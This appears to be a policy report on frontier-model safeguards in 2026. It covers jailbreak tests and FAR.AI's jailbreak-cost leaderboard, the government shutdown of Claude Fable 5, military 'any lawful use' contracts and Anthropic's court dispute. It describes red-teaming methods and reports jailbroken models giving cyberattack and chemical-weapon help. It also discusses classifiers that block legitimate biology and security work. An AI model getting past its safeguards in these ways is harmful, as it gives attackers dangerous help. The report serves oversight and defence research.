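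In April 2026 the Institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted over many steps. A year earlier, finding a jailbreak for requests outside biology could take as little as 10 minutes. Defences against cyber misuse therefore seem to have moved closer in strength to those for biology, although the earlier tests used different models and requests.

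Defences may have improved even though six hours is shorter than the seven the Institute recorded in 2025. Davies says testers develop more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so a model that takes six hours to break in 2026 may have withstood methods that would have broken a 2025 model much sooner.

OpenAI prepared more heavily for its next release, GPT-5.6, which came out in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. According to the security vendor Penligent, the Institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones the Institute reported, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

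These times are for specialists, and the Institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable attack. It does not expect safeguards to keep a dangerous ability from attackers forever, because building an equally capable model gets cheaper over time. Strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay cheap, widespread misuse while defenders and governments prepare.

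### A price for each model

How long an expert takes to jailbreak a model depends heavily on who the expert is. To compare companies, Timm and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four flagship models in July 2026 and estimated what a jailbreak would cost.

The team began with 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which could be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. They tried each of these combinations on harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

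Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened them in three stages. In each domain, a combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on half of 24 new ones. The team ran those that passed on the full set of 72 and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
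|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. A skilled attacker could therefore expect to succeed within the first few tries on either model, at a fraction of the listed price.

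FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because it counts a jailbreak that works in only one domain. None of the expert's 500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for biological requests to Grok 4.5. For cyberattacks alone, the price was $24.

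Grok's maker improved its biological safeguards between versions. The expert's set contained ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, and none of them worked well enough on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier. The Institute found the same unevenness between types of request.

The team used another AI model to judge whether each answer gave real help, then compared its verdicts with human ones on 600 answers. The model reported a successful jailbreak in only 2.3% of the cases where people saw none, but it missed 23.6% of the successes that people found. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests might therefore appear to work on only 69% and fall short of the threshold, so Grok and Gemini probably have more universal jailbreaks than the table shows.

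FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to resist the known techniques in the team's collection and any combination of them that an attacker could readily find. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use, such as monitors for a model's reasoning and separate filters for requests and answers. Grok and Gemini do not meet the standard. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services.

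As FAR.AI says, meeting the standard does not make a model secure. Meeting it matters mainly because a strong safeguard on one model protects the public less when users can switch to another of similar ability that is easy to break.

### What the prices leave out

The prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. That attacker would still have to send many harmful requests and might have accounts banned.

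For the strongest models, the prices may overstate what a specialist would need to spend. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, yet the Institute's testers had found one in six hours a few months earlier. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, that is $1,200 of work. OpenAI had changed its safeguards in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. The testers could also adjust their approach after each failed attempt, which a random search does not do.

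GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same contrast over a shorter time. The Institute repeatedly broke it before its launch, but FAR.AI's combinations all failed against it in the week after. In early August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reported that a universal jailbreak had got the model to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, so the leaderboard's makers do not treat its result as proof that the model is safe.

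The gap between $58 and $14,000 also overstates the difference the tests found. Of the random combinations, 6.3% broke Grok. For Claude Fable 5, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would make it 21 times harder to break at random, but the cost of breaking it is more than 240 times higher. The rest of the gap must come from a higher cost per try or from how the team calculated its lower limit.

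FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute presented an automated attack that can generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

FAR.AI did not directly check whether the answers were correct or would help someone cause harm. It also tested models only in ordinary chats, without tools or long projects. Its tests did not cover conventional weapons other than explosives, or users who split a project into harmless-looking requests, as the rocket builders in Yemen did.

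### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 had already been through a much more public test before FAR.AI tried to break it. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend their systems.

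According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before the launch. The US government, the UK Institute and several private organisations had helped it test the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

On 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior US officials about the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got it to give information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

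Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. White House officials, however, told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them.

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models under export-control powers, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models online.

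Nolan reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The shutdown was fast because Anthropic hosted the model.

Anthropic's senior technical staff travelled to Washington over the weekend. During the next two weeks, the company reviewed Amazon's evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the reported method.

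On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users by name.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after it went offline. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services regained access soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

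Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that officials could test them before release. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

### Was the flaw serious?

Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, and Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic and the White House disagreed about how much this could help an attacker.

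When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. An attacker who used Amazon's method to get these results would have gained nothing beyond what other models already offered.

Anthropic also argues that a small breach is much less dangerous than it looks, because it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. These requests form a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, so a narrow jailbreak may let a user into the margin without unlocking serious attacks. According to Anthropic, the government's testing centre, CAISI, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

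The government was worried about how capable the model behind the safeguards was. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. If somebody could extend Amazon's method to harder tasks, they might get help with attacks that no other public model could provide.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Unnamed sources told Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the method. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

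Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon demonstrated, so it does not rule out that a more skilled attacker could have got further with the same method. But nobody has published evidence that this was possible. The government also lifted its order after Anthropic blocked one method and promised closer cooperation. Officials probably would not have accepted such a limited fix if they had still believed that the safeguards were generally broken.

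The evidence therefore favours Anthropic's description of the flaw as narrow. Its claim that the method gave access only to "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is weaker. Anthropic's statement on the day of the order mentioned the discovery of minor flaws but not the code for exploiting one. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic lists developing such code among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block.

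The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover.

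A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, whatever the other answers are. In December 2021, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have scored well above 0 because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. By this rule, Amazon's finding would probably also score 0.

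Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object that developers still grade jailbreaks of their own models. A company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to call a flaw minor. An outside assessor could have tested whether Amazon's method worked on harder tasks, which would have addressed the government's concern better than Anthropic's comparison did.

### What strict classifiers cost defenders

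The shutdown hurt people who used the models to protect computer systems. Organisations with access to Mythos 5 lost it for two weeks or more, so they could not use it to look for flaws in their own software. Attackers could still use every model the order did not cover.

A more lasting drawback is that the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Fable 5 then passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic has not published how often this happens. Within days of the model's return, some users complained about new restrictions on programming and basic questions about biology.

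Even when the classifiers work as intended, they block legitimate work. Companies hire security professionals to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. These professionals need the same help as criminals, and a classifier has no access to the contract that makes their work legal. Fable 5 therefore blocks both, and Anthropic plans to keep doing so until it has better ways to give only trusted users access.

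OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI admits that these safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model. Verified defenders can apply for fewer restrictions through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

Biologists lost even more, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, Anthropic introduced a new version that reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Doctors and students should notice a large improvement, but researchers in virology, toxicology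 and drug design still cannot use Fable 5 for much of their work.

The strict classifiers also limit what the tests show, because a developer can make a model very hard to jailbreak by blocking nearly everything in a domain. Neither the Institute's hours nor FAR.AI's prices reflect the harmless requests that the model refuses. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after the cyber classifier was tightened and three weeks before the more permissive biology classifier was in place.

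Protecting a model can also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it says this has made its dealings with customers harder.

### How long repairs take

Amazon's warning reached officials on 11 June and the controls ended on 30 June, so the repair of Fable 5 took at most 19 days. The technical work may have been much faster, because some of those 19 days went into negotiations and government testing. Anthropic has not said when the new classifier was ready.

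The repair covers the method in Amazon's report, and the figure of more than 99% applies only to that method. An attacker might still find another method. Anthropic says that when the classifier misses the reported method, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

It can also be hard to tell whether a fix worked. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the Institute found the six-hour jailbreak. But the version OpenAI gave the Institute for retesting had a configuration error, so the testers could not confirm that the final safeguards stopped the attack. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that other outside testers had found and verified.

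These cases had unusually favourable conditions for a quick repair. The Institute works directly with developers, and Amazon's chief executive could call the White House. An independent researcher may have trouble even reaching the right team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that both companies required researchers in their chemical, biological and nuclear risk programmes to keep findings secret even after a repair.

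After the shutdown, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement, and researchers may publish their findings once they agree on a date with the company. Anthropic also promised to monitor important reports around the clock and to start work on countermeasures immediately for the most severe ones.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws because it considers them a long-term problem that needs work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, noting that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

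No developer publishes how long its fixes usually take, and some reports may never lead to a fix. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's maker about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Nine months later, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

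## Armed forces as customers of AI companies

An army that wants to use a commercial model for a forbidden purpose can sometimes avoid the need for a jailbreak by offering the maker a contract and asking for different rules. If the maker agrees, it removes the safeguard itself. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each dropped or relaxed a rule that had limited military use of their AI. Anthropic relaxed most of its rules for the Pentagon, then refused to drop the remaining two.

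### How three companies changed their rules

*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (Biddle, 2024) reports that OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Had Banned Military Use*, some OpenAI employees discovered in 2023, while the ban was in place, that the Pentagon was experimenting with Azure OpenAI, a version of the company's models sold by Microsoft. Microsoft had worked for the Defense Department for decades, and OpenAI's own staff were unsure whether the ban applied to Microsoft's customers. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* calls this an apparent workaround. The Pentagon needed no technical trick because a second company sold the models under its own contract.

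OpenAI then deleted the words "military and warfare". The new policy still forbade using the service to harm oneself or others, for example by developing or using weapons. According to The Decoder, a spokesperson said the aim was universal principles that were easy to remember, but would not say whether the ban on harming others ruled out all military use. OpenAI also told Army Technology that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed. That is a fair reason to make an exception for defensive security, but it does not explain why OpenAI removed the whole ban.

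In November 2024, three days after the first reports on ChatBIT, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors. Llama's acceptable use policy still banned military use by everyone else.

Google kept its restrictions on military work longest. In June 2018, after employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

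Less than fifteen months later, Google had reportedly signed an agreement to supply AI for classified work. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports from April 2026 summarised in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Google told Reuters that providing access to its commercial models under standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security.

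### What an "any lawful use" clause does

A company's usage policy usually forbids more than the law does. An "any lawful use" clause lets the customer do anything the law allows, even if the policy forbids it. When the customer is the government, its own lawyers initially decide whether a use is lawful. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put such a clause into every contract for AI services.

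OpenAI faced the demand when it negotiated to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The clause barred OpenAI from restricting a use on moral grounds, or even because it thought the technology unsuited to the task. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment. OpenAI announced it in February.

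On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The department said that using many suppliers would keep it from becoming dependent on one. As Fudan University notes, using many suppliers also weakens each one's ability to enforce its own policy, since a customer with eight suppliers can do without any one of them.

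The clause may spread beyond the armed forces. According to *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026), the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted rules in March that would require AI suppliers to grant an irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose. A company that objected to a use could not withdraw the licence.

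Such a clause can appear alongside specific limits. Google's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly includes language that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. But the agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If Google and the Pentagon disagreed about whether supervision was "appropriate", the Pentagon could go ahead.

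### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of what followed. It shows that Anthropic had already loosened its rules considerably by January 2026, allowing the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

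In autumn 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions on its use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks targets without a human decision, and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on weapons mainly by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be grave. Anthropic defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, so the Pentagon could still use Claude to watch people in other countries.

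A Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, Fox News reported. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who would have the final word than about what the Pentagon would do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Michael described this as an "approval role" in military operations. Anthropic may have meant the suggestion as a concession, but an officer probably wouldn't want to have to call a supplier during an operation.

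The other source of mistrust was a question an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about its use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei told the department, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael still cited the question as evidence that Anthropic might one day make its software stop working.

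### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the department would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

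Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified network a few hours later that evening, but replacing Claude took longer because the department gave its offices up to 180 days to remove it.

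OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's agreement with the Pentagon reflected its ban on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Both terms sound much like Anthropic's limits. Three days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to rule out domestic surveillance with personal data bought from companies. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press.

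It is not fully clear why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI and Google what it would not accept from Anthropic. In Google's case, the absence of a veto is a likely reason. Personal hostility may also have played a part, judging by Hegseth's public attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance".

The department also wanted the models themselves to refuse less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) cites documents, obtained through a lawsuit, in which the department asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates". There can be good reasons for such a request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But a company that supplies a model trained to refuse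 less is agreeing to remove the same safeguard that the UK AI Security Institute's testers need hours to break.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Congress sends challenges to them to different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March with an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In Washington, the federal appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The final rulings came four weeks apart:

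| Question | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply-chain risk? | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not after delivery | Yes, through the training of each new version |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
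| Was the procedure fair? | No | Yes; a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The difference in the first row comes from the wording of the laws rather than from disagreement between the judges. The older law covers an "adversary", while the 2018 law at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) covers "any person". The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law's narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

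The two courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive. The appeals judges relied on the timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and acted against it only when the talks failed. Lin relied on what officials did next. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here", which an official who expected sabotage would not have written.

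The two findings are easier to reconcile than the judgments suggest. The refused clause probably caused the break, as the appeals court held, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing even unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of a critic explains that better.

Lin and the appeals court also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. SpaceX, by contrast, could disconnect Ukrainian drones in flight. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, that Anthropic trains each one, and that the restrictions it builds in had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Lin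 noted that the Pentagon tests every new version before approving it. Testing should catch a general change in behaviour, but it can't cover every request a soldier might make.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the 2018 law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not restrictions that a supplier openly states. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, shares this concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

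The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore still stands. Even before the second ruling, Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

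The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for this prediction. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against the California ruling as well.

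Anthropic has kept its two limits for about a year since the Pentagon first demanded their removal, but it told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Unlike a jailbreak, where the burden falls on the attacker, this kind of pressure penalizes the company for keeping its safeguards, which gives every other supplier a reason to give way sooner.

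### Who should decide what is allowed?

The best argument for company limits is that the maker knows its product's weaknesses. A manufacturer that thinks its brakes will fail above a certain speed should say so, even to a customer who is legally free to drive faster. Amodei made this argument about autonomous weapons, and it holds even if a company has no better moral judgement than a government.

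Law can also lag behind technology. Separate records of a person's movements, purchases and contacts reveal little until somebody combines them, and a language model makes that easy to do for millions of people. The wording that OpenAI added about commercially bought data suggests that its general promise to obey the law was unclear on this point. On autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying a level. Michael told a Senate hearing in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating".

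Allison-Hope and Levine argue that a company that accepts an "all lawful use" clause from the US government will find it harder to refuse the same clause to a government whose laws permit serious abuses. They propose that companies follow international human rights standards instead. These standards would be more stable than executives' opinions, but someone would still have to decide how to apply them to a particular operation.

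The government argues first that it is more accountable than AI companies, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and officers answer to military law for the orders they give. It also argues that company rules are unstable, since OpenAI and Google have dropped theirs. A government that cannot rely on lawful access has to plan around the changing views of several private firms.

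Commanders must also know in advance what their equipment will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The pace of recent operations supports this argument. A Pentagon official said that US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, or about one every four minutes. No company could review exceptions at that rate, and it is unclear how closely officers could review each target.

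These arguments are strong against a supplier's veto during an operation, but much weaker against a limit that both sides agree on beforehand. A commander can plan around a written rule that Claude will not select targets alone, just as commanders plan around the range of a missile. If the government finds the rule unacceptable, it can buy from another supplier. Lin accepted this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The case for lawful use justifies switching suppliers, but does not by itself justify blacklisting the one that refused.

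### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Someone has to notice when a customer breaks a limit on use, whoever set it. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the military, was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The unit had been using the system since 2022, and much of the data was in the Netherlands.

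Microsoft had reported in May that a review found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. It opened another review after the Guardian's story. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the new review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

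The forbidden use had lasted about three years when Microsoft stopped it, 50 days after the press revealed it. The unit lost a supplier and some convenience but apparently kept its recordings. According to the Guardian's sources, it moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

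Microsoft could switch the services off whenever it chose, so the delay had no technical cause. It said it had not looked at the customer's content, out of respect for privacy, and had relied on its own business records. Those records can show how much storage a customer uses and where, but not whether the files contain phone calls. Most customers would want a cloud company to respect their privacy in this way, but doing so also let a military customer break the rules for years.

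### Who can check a limit

A limit can stand in a public policy, in a contract or in the product itself, and different people can check each:

| Where the limit stands | Example | Who can change it | Who can check whether the customer obeys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public usage policy | OpenAI's ban on military use until 2024 | The company alone | The company, if it can see the use |
| Contract | Google's reported limits on surveillance and weapons | Company and customer together | The customer, and the company if it has access to records; a court if one of them sues |
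| Technical control | Refusals trained into a model | The company, with each new version | The customer, by testing what the model refuses |

Anyone can notice when a public policy's wording changes, as the press did within two days of OpenAI's deletion. But the policy does not show what customers are doing, and it may not apply to them, since the Pentagon's terms for Claude differed from the public's.

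Contracts are more binding but harder for outsiders to see, and most of what they know about the Pentagon's agreements comes from company statements, leaks and lawsuits. The contracting company may know little more about how the customer behaves. Anthropic's two limits were, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit", because the company could neither enforce them technically nor see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a newspaper, as Microsoft did in its own case.

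A technical control such as refusal training works without anyone monitoring use, as long as it stays in the model. A model can refuse to design a nerve agent no matter who asks, but it usually cannot tell whether a list of phone numbers belongs to Americans or whether an officer will review the target it suggests. Anthropic's two limits depend on facts like these, so refusal training could not have replaced the contract.

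Outsiders may not learn how AI was used on classified networks, even after a death. On 28 February 2026, an explosion at a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 165 people. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that an American strike was very likely responsible. Fudan University finds the public evidence insufficient to show that an AI system was involved. Outsiders cannot rule it out either, because they do not know how the target was chosen.

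The same analysis proposes rules on which AI tasks the armed forces must log, a register of changes to a model's safety settings, and independent audits of AI use on classified networks. Auditors with security clearance could carry out the audits without publishing secrets. They would review records after an operation and have no power to stop one, so the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic's terms would not apply to the audits.

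## Estimating how fast safeguards erode

Outsiders cannot tell when a safeguard on a classified network is breached, so they cannot measure how long it lasted. The front in Ukraine is easier to observe, and several researchers have estimated how long a new drone, radio or jammer works there before the other side counters it. Getting past a safeguard is a similar task, so these estimates give a rough idea of how quickly a well-funded opponent adapts when it works on a problem every day.

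### How long an advantage lasts in Ukraine

*Ever-faster weapon cycles* (The Strategist, 2025) provides the clearest sign that the cycle has shortened. It reports that new battlefield technologies were replaced after about seven months in 2022, five or six months in 2023, three or four months in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. The article gives no source for these figures.

Other estimates show no such steady fall. Patt told the US Congress in March 2024 (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*) that a radio lasted about three months before Russian jamming forced users to reprogram or replace it, and that a new weapon worked at its best for only about two weeks. In summer 2025 the drone analyst Samuel Bendett put the cycle at two weeks to three months, according to the think tank CEPA. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on interviews with 38 people, including soldiers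 and drone makers, gives a range of one week to about three months. The range hardly changed in two years, so the cycle may have shortened early in the war and then levelled off.

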